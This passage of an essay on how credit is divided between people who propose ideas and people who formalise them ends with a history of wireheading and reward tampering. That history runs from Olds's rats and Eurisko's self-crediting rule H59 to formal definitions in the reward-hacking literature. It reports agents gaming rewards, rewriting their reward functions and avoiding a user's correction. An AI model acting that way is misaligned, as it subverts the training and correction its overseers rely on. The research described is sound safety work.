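Merton called a discovery that two or more people make independently a "multiple". William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas had listed about 150 of them in 1922. In a 1961 paper that *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes at length, Merton argued that all discoveries are "in principle multiples". On this view, only the discoveries that a single person made need a special explanation. Henry Cavendish, for example, left many of his results unpublished, and other people found them again. Merton also argued that scientists worry about being first because they expect that someone else would otherwise get there, an argument that the historian John Hedley Brooke counts among the more plausible ones.

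If that is right, the first person to have an idea has mostly just reached it sooner than someone else would have. This weakens the proposer's claim to an idea that was already circulating, as HΨ = 0 was by the late 1950s. It also weakens the formaliser's claim, since someone else would presumably have found the definition. Merton did leave room for genius. He thought a great scientist makes alone the discoveries that a considerable number of lesser ones would eventually have made between them.

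Later discoverers are not necessarily superfluous. Merton pointed out that a published discovery can go unnoticed until someone makes it again, so repetition improves the chance that other scientists hear of it. The idea of multiple discovery is itself an example. Macaulay, Comte, Engels and Einstein had all remarked on it before Merton, and by his account it had been "condemned to repetition without extension" for at least a century and a half. Merton was not the first to propose the idea, but he drew out its consequences, and people now attach his name to it.

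Recent evidence partly supports Merton. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, searched more than 40 million journal articles for papers that independently displaced the same earlier reference, meaning roughly that later authors cited the new paper and stopped citing the old one. They found that breakthroughs do tend to have several independent discoverers. But the number of discoverers does not follow the Poisson distribution expected if every discovery had the same small chance of occurring to each of many scientists. With an average of one discoverer per discovery, a Poisson distribution gives six or more discoverers less than one time in a thousand. The real distribution has a long tail, so some discoveries have far more independent discoverers than others. This is a looser test than Merton's, because two papers can displace the same reference without containing the same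 idea.

### Fame, success and eponyms

The Matthew effect takes its name from a verse in the Gospel of Matthew about giving more to those who already have. In *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968), Merton found it mainly when people of unequal reputation write a paper together or make the same discovery separately. He relied on the sociologist Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with Nobel laureates, and later wrote that she should have been a joint author.

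One of the laureates described a case that looks a lot like a proposer losing credit to the people who made an idea usable. A man had an idea for an experiment and tried to get someone to do it, but nobody would, and people practically forgot about it. Eventually three others did the experiment and won the Nobel Prize. The laureate said of the man, "As it is, he's a footnote". Merton treated this as an approximate case of the Matthew effect, but it fits awkwardly. The three became famous because of the experiment, so their fame can't explain why they got the credit for it.

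Merton also thought that the Matthew effect could help science even when it was unfair to scientists. One study he cited found that any one chemist reads about 0.5% of the articles in chemistry journals. A well-known name helps a paper get noticed, and a laureate told Zuckerman that if he left his name off a student's paper, it might go unread. By the same reasoning, a prominent researcher who formalises an obscure idea may help it get noticed while taking most of the credit.

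People can also lose credit because their idea succeeds. Merton called this "obliteration by incorporation". As Muller explains in *A Mertonian Toolkit*, a field absorbs an idea so thoroughly that people keep using it but stop citing whoever first formulated it. This can happen to a formaliser as easily as to a proposer. For example, few people who use a Markov decision process cite anyone for the definition.

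The statistician Stephen Stigler proposed in 1980 that "no scientific discovery is named after its original discoverer". He called this Stigler's law of eponymy and credited Merton with discovering it, so that the law would apply to itself. The law is partly a joke, but Stigler had serious examples. Siméon Denis Poisson published the Cauchy distribution 29 years before Augustin-Louis Cauchy wrote about it, and Irénée-Jules Bienaymé proved Chebyshev's inequality more than a decade before Pafnuty Chebyshev did.

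Stigler's explanation matters more here than the law. Historians do not hand out eponyms. Working scientists do, usually without any special knowledge of the history, and a name rarely catches on unless the people using it are distant in time or place from the person it honours. By then they are rewarding general stature more than a particular piece of work. If so, an eponym is poor evidence of who did what, and the reasons people gave at the time are better evidence. (Wheeler was writing "DeWitt equation" within four months of DeWitt's letter, which is unusually fast.)

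### Reading a clear result into an older text

Merton's and Stigler's work can both give the impression that someone always had the idea earlier. Merton recognised this risk, and in an essay on the history of sociological theory, which he included in the 1968 edition of *Social Theory and Social Structure*, he distinguished degrees of resemblance between an earlier text and a later discovery. In a true rediscovery, the two are the same in substance or function. An anticipation overlaps with the later idea but draws out fewer of its implications. An adumbration only vaguely foreshadows the later idea, and its author follows up almost none of the consequences.

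Merton coined "adumbrationism" for the practice of searching old texts for foreshadowings to show that nothing is new. But a clear statement of an idea changes how people read earlier, vaguer ones. Someone who knows the theorem can pick out the one sentence in an old essay that resembles it and ignore the sentences that point elsewhere. The essay's first readers had no reason to read it that way.

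Credit for the Matthew effect has itself been disputed. The physicist David Mermin credited it to Merton in a 2004 column in Physics Today. Berry (2005), in *Misattribution and the Matthew Effect*, replied that chemistry students had known the phenomenon for decades as "Matthew's rule", from a textbook copyrighted in 1944, and that crediting Merton was a superb example of the effect. *Proper Citation of the Matthew Effect*, also in Physics Today, reports that the 1950 edition of the textbook, by Louis and Mary Fieser, quotes the verse from Matthew in a footnote to a chemical rule. The rule says that when water is removed from an alcohol, the hydrogen comes preferentially from the neighbouring carbon atom that has less of it. The book does not contain the term "Matthew effect", and the footnote is not about scientists or credit.

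Mermin (2005), in *Misattribution and the Matthew Effect*, pointed out that a misattribution is a Matthew effect only when one possible source is overwhelmingly more distinguished than the others. He gave Richard Feynman and himself as an example, having found his own phrase "shut up and calculate" credited to Feynman.

Merton's distinctions suggest judging a dispute between a proposer and a formaliser by what a competent reader would have understood from the informal statement before the formal one existed, and by whether the proposer drew any of the consequences that made the formal version important. A proposer who passes this test has at least anticipated the result. But the test is hard to apply fairly, because people who are able to apply it have usually read the formal version.

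### Jaffe and Quinn on speculative mathematics

Mathematicians have argued about this division of labour more directly than sociologists have. By the early 1990s, physicists working on string theory and quantum fields were making striking mathematical claims without proofs. Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn responded in 1993 with *"Theoretical mathematics"*, an article in the Bulletin of the American Mathematical Society. They accepted that mathematics needs speculation, and they compared speculation to theoretical physics and proof to experiment. In physics, however, theorists and experimenters are separate groups, and each gets credit for its own part. Mathematics had no such arrangement, so someone who announced a result with a sketchy argument could get the credit for a theorem.

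Jaffe and Quinn feared that this would create dead areas. Once a confident theoriser has claimed a result, others can't safely build on it, because they don't know which parts are reliable. They also have little reason to do the hard work of supplying the missing proof, since the result is already credited to someone else. One of their examples was William Thurston, who had announced a major theorem about three-dimensional spaces but never published the complete proof. They called his claim a roadblock for many investigators.

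Jaffe and Quinn proposed that authors label speculative work as speculative, writing "conjecture" instead of "theorem" and "predict" instead of "show". They also wanted mathematicians to reserve "a major share of credit" for the rigorous work that validates a result. This is probably the most explicit case anyone has made for crediting the person who makes an idea rigorous. They argued that nobody would do enough of this work without a reward, not that proving is nobler than guessing.

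Jaffe and Quinn's argument carries over to definitions only in part. A mathematical conjecture usually has terms exact enough that everyone knows what would count as proving it, but an informal idea about machines that resist being switched off does not. The formaliser therefore has to decide what the claim is, which the prover does not, and this extra work might justify a larger share of the credit. But the formaliser can also choose a definition that makes the theorem easy, a freedom the prover lacks.

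### Atiyah, Thurston and the other replies

The Bulletin printed replies from more than a dozen mathematicians and physicists in 1994. Michael Atiyah, who had done much to bring the two fields together, agreed that authors should distinguish proofs from heuristic arguments. But he disliked the general attitude, which he thought would condemn mathematics to "an arthritic old age". He wrote that new ideas are often dubious in their creative phase, and that people working on them need the freedom to act in a more "buccaneering style". He cited Leonhard Euler, who calculated freely with series that have no sum in the ordinary sense.

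Euler's series show how such speculation can pay off. He maintained that

1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … = 1/4,

though the running totals 1, −1, 2, −2 and so on get further and further apart. The claim makes sense if one attaches powers of a number x to the terms. For x between 0 and 1,

1 − 2x + 3x² − 4x³ + … = 1/(1 + x)²,

and the right-hand side approaches 1/4 as x approaches 1. Mathematicians eventually took this limit as a definition of the sum. They call it Abel summation, after Niels Abel, who thought that divergent series were an invention of the devil. Atiyah's point holds here, because a rule against publishing such things would have delayed something true. It is less clear that labelling them would have, and labelling was what Jaffe and Quinn actually proposed.

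Benoit Mandelbrot was much harsher and compared their plan to a police state. Thurston wrote the longest and best-known reply, *On proof and progress in mathematics*. He argued that mathematicians produce human understanding rather than theorems, and that splitting the profession into speculators and provers only entrenches the habit of counting theorems.

Thurston's main evidence was what had happened to foliations, the subject he started in. A foliation fills a space with layers, as pages fill a closed book. On a surface, the layers are curves. Parallel circles cover the surface of a doughnut, but lines of latitude on a sphere shrink to points at the poles, and every other arrangement of curves on a sphere also fails somewhere. The two surfaces differ in their Euler characteristic, which is the number of corners minus edges plus faces when a surface is divided into polygons. A cube, which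 counts as a sphere for this purpose, gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, while a doughnut gives 0. In the 1970s he proved that a closed smooth space of any dimension has a foliation with layers one dimension smaller exactly when its Euler characteristic is zero.

Thurston proved several other dramatic theorems within a few years and published the most important of them properly. Mathematicians then left the field. They advised one another not to go into foliations because Thurston was cleaning the subject out, and some told him, as a compliment, that he was killing it. He thought interesting questions remained, and he blamed the departures on his papers, which were hard to follow for anyone without his background, and on the way mathematicians reward each other. Newcomers wanted to understand the subject for themselves, but they also needed "theorem-credits", and he seemed to be leaving them too few.

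When Thurston moved on to three-dimensional spaces, he concentrated on writing lecture notes and teaching people his ways of thinking, and left much of the proving to them. By his account, what Jaffe and Quinn regarded as negligence was partly a lesson from his work on foliations, a field that colleagues had left. He was defending himself, and one person's memory of why colleagues left a field is limited evidence, but later events support his account. In 2002 and 2003 Grigori Perelman proved the full geometrisation conjecture, of which Thurston had announced an important case. Mathematicians credit Perelman with the proof and still name the conjecture after Thurston.

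People stayed away from both Jaffe and Quinn's dead areas and Thurston's abandoned field for much the same reason, which was that they expected someone else to get all the credit for whatever they did next. This happened although Jaffe and Quinn complained of too few proofs and Thurston had supplied a great many.

### Why reward only the first to finish?

Science usually gives all the credit for a result to whoever gets there first, and none to a rival who finishes a week later. In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), the philosopher Michael Strevens asked what could justify this when the rival may have shown as much effort and skill. He argued that a second discovery of the same thing is worth almost nothing to society, so society wants the best chance of at least one success, and that the priority rule encourages researchers to divide themselves among projects in a way that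 serves this goal.

In an example with invented numbers, two teams are working independently towards the same result, using different methods. Team A has a 60% chance of success and team B has 20%. A newcomer could raise A's chance to 70% or B's to 32%.

Suppose team A has a 60% chance of success and team B has a 20% chance, and a newcomer would raise A's chance by 10 percentage points or B's by 12. If every success earned full credit, the newcomer would add more expected credit by joining B (0.12 against 0.10). But society would prefer the newcomer to join A, because that raises the chance that at least one team succeeds from 1 − 0.4 × 0.8 = 68% to 76%, while joining B raises it only to 72.8%. Under the priority rule, only the first team to succeed gets credit. If each team is equally likely to be first when both succeed, each loses half its expected credit in those cases. The newcomer then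 adds 0.10 × (1 − 0.2/2) = 0.09 to A's expected credit or 0.12 × (1 − 0.6/2) = 0.084 to B's, so a newcomer whose reward depends on what they add will choose A.

The rule does better than rewarding every success, but it does not always lead to the best choice for society. If the newcomer could raise B's chance of success to 35%, joining B would add 0.105 of credit, so the newcomer would choose B, although joining A would still be better for society.

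Strevens's argument does not mean that duplicated effort is a waste. Merton had objected to that idea in 1963, when funding agencies were trying to eliminate duplication. If each team has an independent 30% chance of solving a hard problem, one team will probably fail, but the chance that at least one of five teams succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁵ = 83%. A sixth team adds only about 5 percentage points. Merton wanted to know the best number of teams, and admitted that he had barely formulated the problem.

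### Discoveries with two stages

Strevens's argument depends on the second success being nearly worthless. That assumption is plausible when two people prove the same theorem, but it fails when one person states an idea and another formalises it, because the formaliser adds something that society did not have. A rule that rewards the first to finish must also define finishing, which here could mean stating the idea or proving the theorem. If stating the idea is enough, nobody has a reason to formalise it, but if only the theorem counts, people with ideas they can't formalise have a reason to keep them to themselves.

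One can treat the two stages as separate races and reward the first to finish each. Strevens's reasoning then works within each race, but someone still has to divide the credit between them. As an illustration, suppose that the total credit for an idea is 1, that proposing it costs 0.2 in time and effort, and that formalising it costs 0.5. The work as a whole is worth doing, since 1 is more than 0.7. If the proposer's share is s, the proposer gains s − 0.2 and the formaliser gains (1 − s) − 0.5. Here is what each would gain if both did the work:

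| Proposer's share | Proposer's gain | Formaliser's gain | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.2 | 0.5 | Nobody proposes the idea |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | Both do the work |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | −0.1 | The idea stays informal |
| 1 | 0.8 | −0.5 | The idea stays informal |

Both steps are worth doing only if s lies between 0.2 and 0.5. Giving everything to either person stops the work.

The range shrinks if the proposer can't be sure that anyone will formalise the idea. Suppose the proposer gets credit only if someone does, and puts the chance at 50%. The expected credit is then 0.5s, which covers the cost of 0.2 only if s is at least 0.4. At 40%, s has to be exactly 0.5, and below 40% no division works. Giving proposers some credit before anyone knows whether the idea will be formalised would solve this, and citing an informal post does roughly that.

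The example leaves out at least two things. First, one person may be able to do both steps, and then winner-takes-all is fine, because that person puts in 0.7 and receives 1. A field that gives all the credit to formalisers will therefore lose ideas mainly from people without mathematical training. Second, credit is not really a fixed sum. A formaliser who cites the proposer gives up very little, and may gain by showing that the problem mattered to someone else. The example fits eponyms and sentences like "this concept was introduced by" better than it fits citations, because a concept can carry only a few names and readers remember only a few.

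### Who deserves it?

The argument from incentives covers only which way of assigning credit would be useful. A field might get the most work done by giving little credit to people who would have done the work anyway, and those people could still complain that they deserved more.

One argument for crediting the proposer is that the formaliser would otherwise have had nothing to formalise. Noticing a problem that nobody else takes seriously can be harder than solving it, and it is riskier because most such ideas lead to nothing. The proposer is also more likely to lack the standing to insist on credit. However, Merton's multiples suggest that many people may have had the idea, and his warning about adumbrations fully applies. A vague statement is compatible with several definitions, so its author can claim whichever one succeeds and disown the failures. This objection is much weaker when the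 proposer gave a detailed argument and listed desiderata, because readers can then check what the statement ruled out.

A defender of the formaliser can reply that nobody can find out whether an idea is true until it is exact, and that people can agree with an inexact idea for years while meaning different things by it. Jaffe and Quinn's point about incentives also supports the formaliser, because formalising is slow and easily dismissed as tidying up. But a formaliser who picks a tractable definition may have changed the subject, which was Strawson's complaint about explication. Even when the definition is good, Thurston would ask how much it added to anyone's understanding, and sometimes the theorem confirms a point everyone already understood.

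Dividing the credit by contribution avoids having to choose. Mathematicians do this fairly well, since a conjecture and its proof can be named after different people. In 2010, Perelman declined the Clay Mathematics Institute's million-dollar prize for proving the Poincaré conjecture, and said that Richard Hamilton, who had devised the method he used, had contributed no less than he had. But nobody has a principled way to set the shares, and the costs in the example above are easy to invent and nearly impossible to measure. Even a careful division may be lost when people repeat it. One of the chemists Zuckerman interviewed said that when people saw his name on a paper, they tended to remember it and forget the others.

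## 1954 to 2026: from wireheading to formal definitions of reward tampering

Credit is hardest to divide by contribution when the contributors were working on different problems, as they were with reward tampering. An agent tampers with its reward when it raises that reward by changing the process that produces it instead of doing the intended task. Wireheading, the older and less formal term, means that an agent stimulates its own reward signal. Before anyone defined the idea, it had appeared in laboratory work on rats, a science fiction story and a program that invented its own rules. It has had at least four definitions since 2011.

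### Rats, a novella and Eurisko

In the early 1950s the psychologist James Olds was studying a part of the midbrain that controls sleep, and one of his electrodes missed its target. Thompson (1999), in *James Olds*, quotes Olds's description of what followed. Olds gave a rat's brain a mild shock whenever the rat went to one corner of a large box, and the rat kept going back there. By the next day he could lead it almost anywhere in the box by rewarding each step with another shock. He then withheld food for 24 hours and put the rat on a T-shaped platform with food at the end of both arms. It learned to go to a point halfway down the right arm, where it received the stimulation, and never went on to the food.

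Olds and his colleague Peter Milner also let rats stimulate themselves by pressing a lever, and reported the discovery in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions* (1954). The Next Web (2021) gives the rate as 1,920 presses an hour, about one every two seconds. Some neuroscientists now suspect that the rats craved the stimulation without enjoying it.

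The rats have become a stock example in AI safety. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) write that the rats forgot to eat and sleep, but in Olds's own account the first rat wandered off and fell asleep after several visits to corner A. More importantly, the rats did not tamper with anything, since the experimenters put in the wire and supplied the lever. The experiment showed that an animal can prefer a direct signal to the food it needs, but not that an animal or a machine would look for a way to reach its own reward system.

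Larry Niven coined the word "wirehead" in a 1969 novella. Its detective investigates a man who has apparently starved to death with a device plugged into the back of his head, stimulating his pleasure centre. Niven's wireheads are people rather than AI systems, and they choose the short circuit for themselves, which the rats could not do.

The first machine in this history is Eurisko, a program by Douglas Lenat of Stanford University that looked for new concepts and rules of thumb in fields such as set theory and the design of naval fleets. It gave each rule a number for its worth. In *EURISKO* (1983), Lenat described a rule called H59 whose worth quickly rose to 999, nearly the highest possible. He was puzzled at first, then found that whenever the program made a valuable conjecture, H59 listed itself as one of the discoverers. Eurisko's rules could change any of its code, including any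 safeguard Lenat added, so he eventually put a small part of the code where the rest of the program could not modify it.

H59 is recognisably a case of reward tampering, because the worth numbers measured usefulness only as long as the rules did not alter the records. Lenat saw that the problem was general, calling it a "generic type of finessing". But H59 had no goal or plan. Eurisko generated many rules and favoured those with high numbers, so a rule that falsified its own number was likely to do well. Lenat gave the episode one paragraph of a 38-page paper, as an example of a strange bug, and did not predict that later machines would do the same.

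### Two opposite predictions

General claims about goal-directed machines appeared in the 2000s, and two of them seem to contradict each other. The first concerned AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of an agent that learns from rewards. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could produce, gives simpler ones more weight, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No real computer could run it. According to LessWrong (2020), Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on the SL4 mailing list, apparently in January 2005, that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel, and that its users could then no longer train it through that channel.

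The AI researcher Steve Omohundro made the second prediction. In *The basic AI drives* (2008), he argued that almost all advanced systems would protect their utility functions from modification and their "utility measurement systems from corruption", though he allowed for exceptions. On this reasoning, a machine whose goal is to make diamonds would protect its diamond counter, because a counter stuck on a high number does not make any diamonds.

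Both predictions are plausible because "its reward" can mean either the signal the agent receives or the thing that signal is supposed to measure. An agent that maximises the signal has a reason to seize the channel that delivers it, while an agent that cares about the thing being measured has a reason to guard that channel. Carnap found the same kind of ambiguity in "confirms", and in both cases a definition had to separate the two meanings before anyone could prove much about either.

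### The delusion box

In 2011 Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, gave the AIXI version a mathematical form. They placed a "delusion box" between the agent and the world. The box is a program, d, that the agent writes for itself as part of each action, and it can replace what the world sends with anything at all:

oₜ = d(aₜ, oₜᵉ).

Here aₜ is the agent's action at time t, oₜᵉ is the observation that the world sends, and oₜ is the one that the agent receives. At the start the box passes everything through unchanged. Ring and Orseau asked what four kinds of agent would do with it:

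| Agent | What it maximises | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | Reward, which arrives as part of the observation | Sets the reward to its maximum |
| Goal-seeking | Reaching a goal that it recognises from its observations, the sooner the better | Fakes the observations if that is quicker |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its own observations | Makes them predictable |
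| Knowledge-seeking | What it learns about its environment | Avoids constant use, because the box hides the world |

The argument for the reinforcement-learning agent includes a threshold. Suppose the agent gives probability P to the existence of a box, and expects an average reward of r̄ per step, out of a possible 1, if there is a box and it works honestly instead. Programming the box to show 1 is worth at least P. Working honestly is worth at most Pr̄ + (1 − P), even if the agent would earn the maximum in every world without a box. The first number is larger once

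P > 1/(2 − r̄).

If honest work earns 0.5, the agent will use the box by the time P passes two thirds, and if it earns 0.9, by the time P passes 91%. The goal-seeking agent will cheat at a much lower probability when cheating saves time, because each extra step halves the value of reaching its goal. If faking success takes three observations and achieving it takes ten actions, a probability above 2³⁻¹⁰, or 1 in 128, is enough.

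Ring and Orseau then let the world read and modify the agent's code. A reinforcement-learning agent receiving perfect reward could now lose it, because a modified version of the agent might stop operating the box. In a simplified case, they argued that the optimal agent behaves exactly like one whose only task is to preserve its own code. By this argument, a wireheaded machine would not necessarily be harmless, since it would still pay attention to anything outside that could interfere with it. Nothing about the rats or H59 had suggested this.

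The paper offers "statements" and "arguments" in place of theorems and proofs, though it includes proofs where the authors could give them, so its rigour is closer to a physicist's than a mathematician's. Other researchers accepted it at that standard. It shared the 2011 Solomonoff AGI Theory Prize with a companion paper. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* cites it, along with a paper by Daniel Dewey, for the claim that a reinforcement learner may wirehead, then sets such agents aside and discusses agents that value states of the world.

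### Rewards that can be wrong

The agent in the delusion box takes over its own inputs, but an agent can also get unearned reward without taking over anything. In 2016 OpenAI researchers described an agent trained on a boat-racing game that learned to score highly by circling in a lagoon and hitting the same targets, while losing every race. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) used the term "reward hacking" for a wide range of failures, from an agent that exploits a software bug in its reward function to a cleaning robot that makes messes so it can clean them up.

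Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, wanted one definition that would cover the boat, the wirehead and a robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower. An ordinary Markov decision process cannot describe any of them as failures, because it has only one reward function and that function is correct by definition. Their corrupt-reward MDP adds a corruption function C. In a state s with true reward R(s), the agent observes

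R̂(s) = C(s, R(s)).

The corruption function C leaves the reward unchanged in an honest state and can change it to any other number in a corrupt one. An agent's regret is how much less true reward it gets than the best policy chosen with full knowledge of the environment.

Suppose an agent can move freely between three states and stay in any of them. Their true rewards are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, but the agent observes a reward of 1.0 in the third. If it maximises observed reward, it tries all three states and settles in the third. It then gets 0.1 a step instead of 0.5, so its regret grows by 0.4 a step and reaches 40 after a hundred steps.

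It is tempting to say that the agent should distrust a display that looks too good. But consider a second world in which the true rewards are 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 and the displays are the same as before:

| State | Displayed reward | True reward in world A | Regret per step in A | True reward in world B | Regret per step in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
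| 3 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0 |

A suspicious agent that stays in state 1 does perfectly in world A and loses 0.4 a step in world B. The agent sees the same numbers in both worlds, so it has to behave the same way in both, and its two regrets always add up to 0.4. At best, it can limit its loss to 0.2 a step in either world, for example by dividing its time equally between states 1 and 3.

The no-free-lunch theorem of Everitt and colleagues generalises this. If every true reward function and every corruption function is possible, the worst-case regret of any policy is at least half that of the worst policy. The proof pairs each world with another in which each true reward r becomes 1 − r and the corruption function changes to keep the displayed rewards the same. An agent's true rewards in the two worlds then add up to a fixed total, as they do in the table.

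Everitt and colleagues note that this is not surprising, because the observed reward carries no information if every kind of corruption is possible. The main consequence of the theorem is that a designer has to state how the observed reward is connected to the true one. Even fairly strong assumptions may not be enough. They constructed environments with at most two corrupt states and plenty of states with high true reward, in which an agent that maximises its best estimate of the true reward still loses 1 − 1/n in reward per step, where n is the number of states that might be corrupt. With ten such states, the loss is 0.9 out of a possible 1.

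A better source of information helps more. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns a state's reward only by being in that state, so no other reading can contradict an inflated one. Suppose instead that the agent can also get readings of a state's reward from other states, such as one where a supervisor carefully evaluates it. If at most q states give false readings, the agent can learn a state's true reward by majority vote once more than 2q states provide a reading of it. Suppose all three states in world A provide readings of every state's reward, and only state 3 gives false ones. The readings for state 3 are then 0.1, 0.1 and 1.0. Since three is more than 2 × 1, an agent that knows that at most one state is corrupt can conclude that state 3 is worth 0.1, and it goes to state 1. Anyone could have suggested getting a second opinion without the formal definition, but the definition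 makes it possible to calculate how many opinions are enough.

### Changing the reward function or fooling it

Two years later, Tom Everitt returned to the subject with Marcus Hutter, Ramana Kumar and Victoria Krakovna, in the paper that retold the story of the rats. They set aside agents, such as the boat, that only exploit a badly chosen reward, and asked when an agent has a reason to interfere with the reward process itself. The philosophy journal Synthese published the paper in 2021.

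They used causal influence diagrams, in which squares represent the agent's decisions, diamonds its rewards and circles everything else, with arrows for causal influence. An agent can have a reason to influence something as a means to reward only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from one of its decisions to a reward, though such a path does not guarantee that the agent has that reason.

In these diagrams the reward at time t is R(Sₜ; Θₜ), where Sₜ is the state of the world and Θₜ stands for the settings of the reward function. The designer wants the agent to earn reward along the path

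action → state → reward.

If the agent can alter the settings, there is a second path,

action → settings of the reward function → reward,

which Everitt and colleagues call reward function tampering. A third path exists if the reward function sees only an observation of the world and the agent can interfere with how that observation is made:

action → observation process → observation → reward.

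A self-driving car tampers with its reward function's input if it exploits a bug in its satellite navigation to appear to have arrived. The reward function is unchanged and works as written, but it receives a false report. The delusion box is another example, and H59 probably is too, since it altered the record of discoverers but not the formula for worth.

A small computer game shows how differently agents can behave when they are able to change their own reward functions. The agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area and receives

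Θ_diamond × (diamonds in the area) + Θ_rock × (rocks in the area).

The intended settings are +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks, but the initial settings mistakenly reward rocks instead. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects the settings. The agent can also switch either setting between −1 and +1 by standing on a particular square. A standard reinforcement learner sets both to +1 and collects everything. With one diamond and one rock in the goal area, it observes a reward of 2, while the intended reward is 1 − 1 = 0.

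One remedy is to have the agent judge its plans by its current reward function. At time k it maximises the sum of R(Sₜ; Θₖ) over future times t, using its current settings Θₖ where a standard agent would use Θₜ, so it gains nothing by changing the settings to make future rewards higher. Its behaviour still depends on how it plans. If it expects its later self to follow the later settings, it will protect the present ones, so it avoids the user and goes on gathering rocks. An agent that plans as if its present settings would always guide it has no reason to protect or change them, so it lets the user correct it and gathers diamonds.

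Omohundro's prediction describes the agent that avoids the user, while the prediction on the SL4 list describes the standard reinforcement learner. This difference is hard to see until someone has written down what each design maximises. The diagrams also exposed easily missed assumptions. For instance, the remedy works only if the reward function has no direct effect on the world. If other agents can read an agent's reward function, the agent might change it to convince them that it will cooperate.

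Everitt and colleagues wrote that Jürgen Schmidhuber may have been the first to encounter reward function tampering, in 2007, while designing programs that could rewrite any part of their own code. They said he had proposed judging plans by the current reward function. They credited Bill Hibbard with proposing in 2012 to remedy input tampering by basing rewards on the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its raw observations. They said that most of their design principles were already in the literature, and that they had worked out the assumptions under which each one succeeds.

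### When one reward can stand in for another

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked a more abstract question. Suppose a designer has a true reward function and a proxy that stands in for it. Could improving an agent by the proxy's standard ever make it worse by the true one? Write J₁(π) and J₂(π) for the value of a policy π under the two functions. The pair is hackable, relative to a given set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ with

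J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′),

so that the two functions rank them in opposite orders.

In one of their examples, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room has a true value of 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is incomplete but unhackable, because no set of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy while having a lower true value. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, which has twice the true value.

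The three-state example is also hackable, since the display ranks staying in state 3 above staying in state 1. It remains hackable even if an engineer repairs the third display so that it shows 0.2. The displays are then 0.5, 0.2 and 0.2 against true rewards of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, and they never reverse the order of two states. But an agent may also act at random. Suppose it goes to state 1 with probability 10% and otherwise to state 3, and stays in whichever state it reaches. Its average displayed reward is 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.23 a step, which is higher than the 0.2 for staying in state 2. Its average true reward is 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.14, which is lower than 0.2.

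Skalse and colleagues proved that this nearly always happens. If the set contains every policy, including random ones, a pair is unhackable only if one function gives all policies the same value or both rank all policies in the same order. This is because a policy's value is a weighted sum of rewards, with weights that depend on how often the agent visits each state. Gradually adjusting those weights can turn almost any difference between two reward functions into a reversal in how they rank policies. But if the set is finite and at least two of its policies differ in how often they visit each state, every reward function forms an unhackable pair with some other function that neither ranks the policies in the same order nor gives them all the same value.

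They concluded that reward functions learned from data are almost certainly hackable and so unsafe to optimise without limit. They also called their definition "arguably too strict", because it counts reversals that would never occur in training. An agent learning to wash dishes could in principle solve climate change and leave the dishes dirty, which is enough to make the dishwashing reward hackable. A hackable reward also does not always lead to hacking. They cite experiments by Pan and colleagues in which optimising a deliberately flawed reward led to hacking in five of nine settings.

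### The strict definition and the loose term

In their 2022 paper, Skalse and colleagues say they give the "first formal definition" of reward hacking. They also call the true and corrupted rewards in a 2017 paper "exactly analogous" to their own true reward and proxy. These statements are compatible because the 2017 paper defined a setting in which the observed reward can differ from the true one, while the 2022 paper defined a test for whether such a difference could let an agent increase the proxy while lowering the true reward. But readers who remember only the word "first" will probably credit Skalse and colleagues with more than they claim.

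The formalisers also disagree about whether tampering is a separate problem. Skalse and colleagues treat it as a special case of reward hacking. They consider the line between tampering and other ways of gaming a reward somewhat imprecise, because a reward function could in principle forbid tampering if the state of the world records its effects. Everitt and colleagues had already pointed out that nobody can identify reward function tampering in a standard MDP without first specifying which part of the world is the reward function and which influences on it are improper. Skalse and colleagues' 2022 definition uses only the values of policies, so it treats a boat that circles in a lagoon and a boat that rewrites its own score alike if their policies have the same values. This definition is more general, but it leaves out what made wireheading a distinctive idea.

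Some recent papers use the strict definition, and others use the term loosely. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls the 2022 definition canonical and uses it to prove that a repaired reward function is unhackable. The proof compares only two policies, the best one under the repaired reward and a reference policy, so the impossibility result does not rule it out. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) also cites Skalse and colleagues, but uses "reward hacking" to mean any effective but unintended way to obtain reward. It divides cases into flawed rewards and environment loopholes, and acknowledges that the boundary is fuzzy. This broader meaning is close to the one in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which it also cites, and someone could apply it without having read the 2022 definition.

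### Was there an obstacle?

The first of the four conditions from the Wheeler-DeWitt case clearly holds, because the bare statement of the idea was available before 2011. By then, Lenat had described a real instance of the problem, Schmidhuber had encountered it in his own design, and the argument about AIXI had been on a mailing list for about six years.

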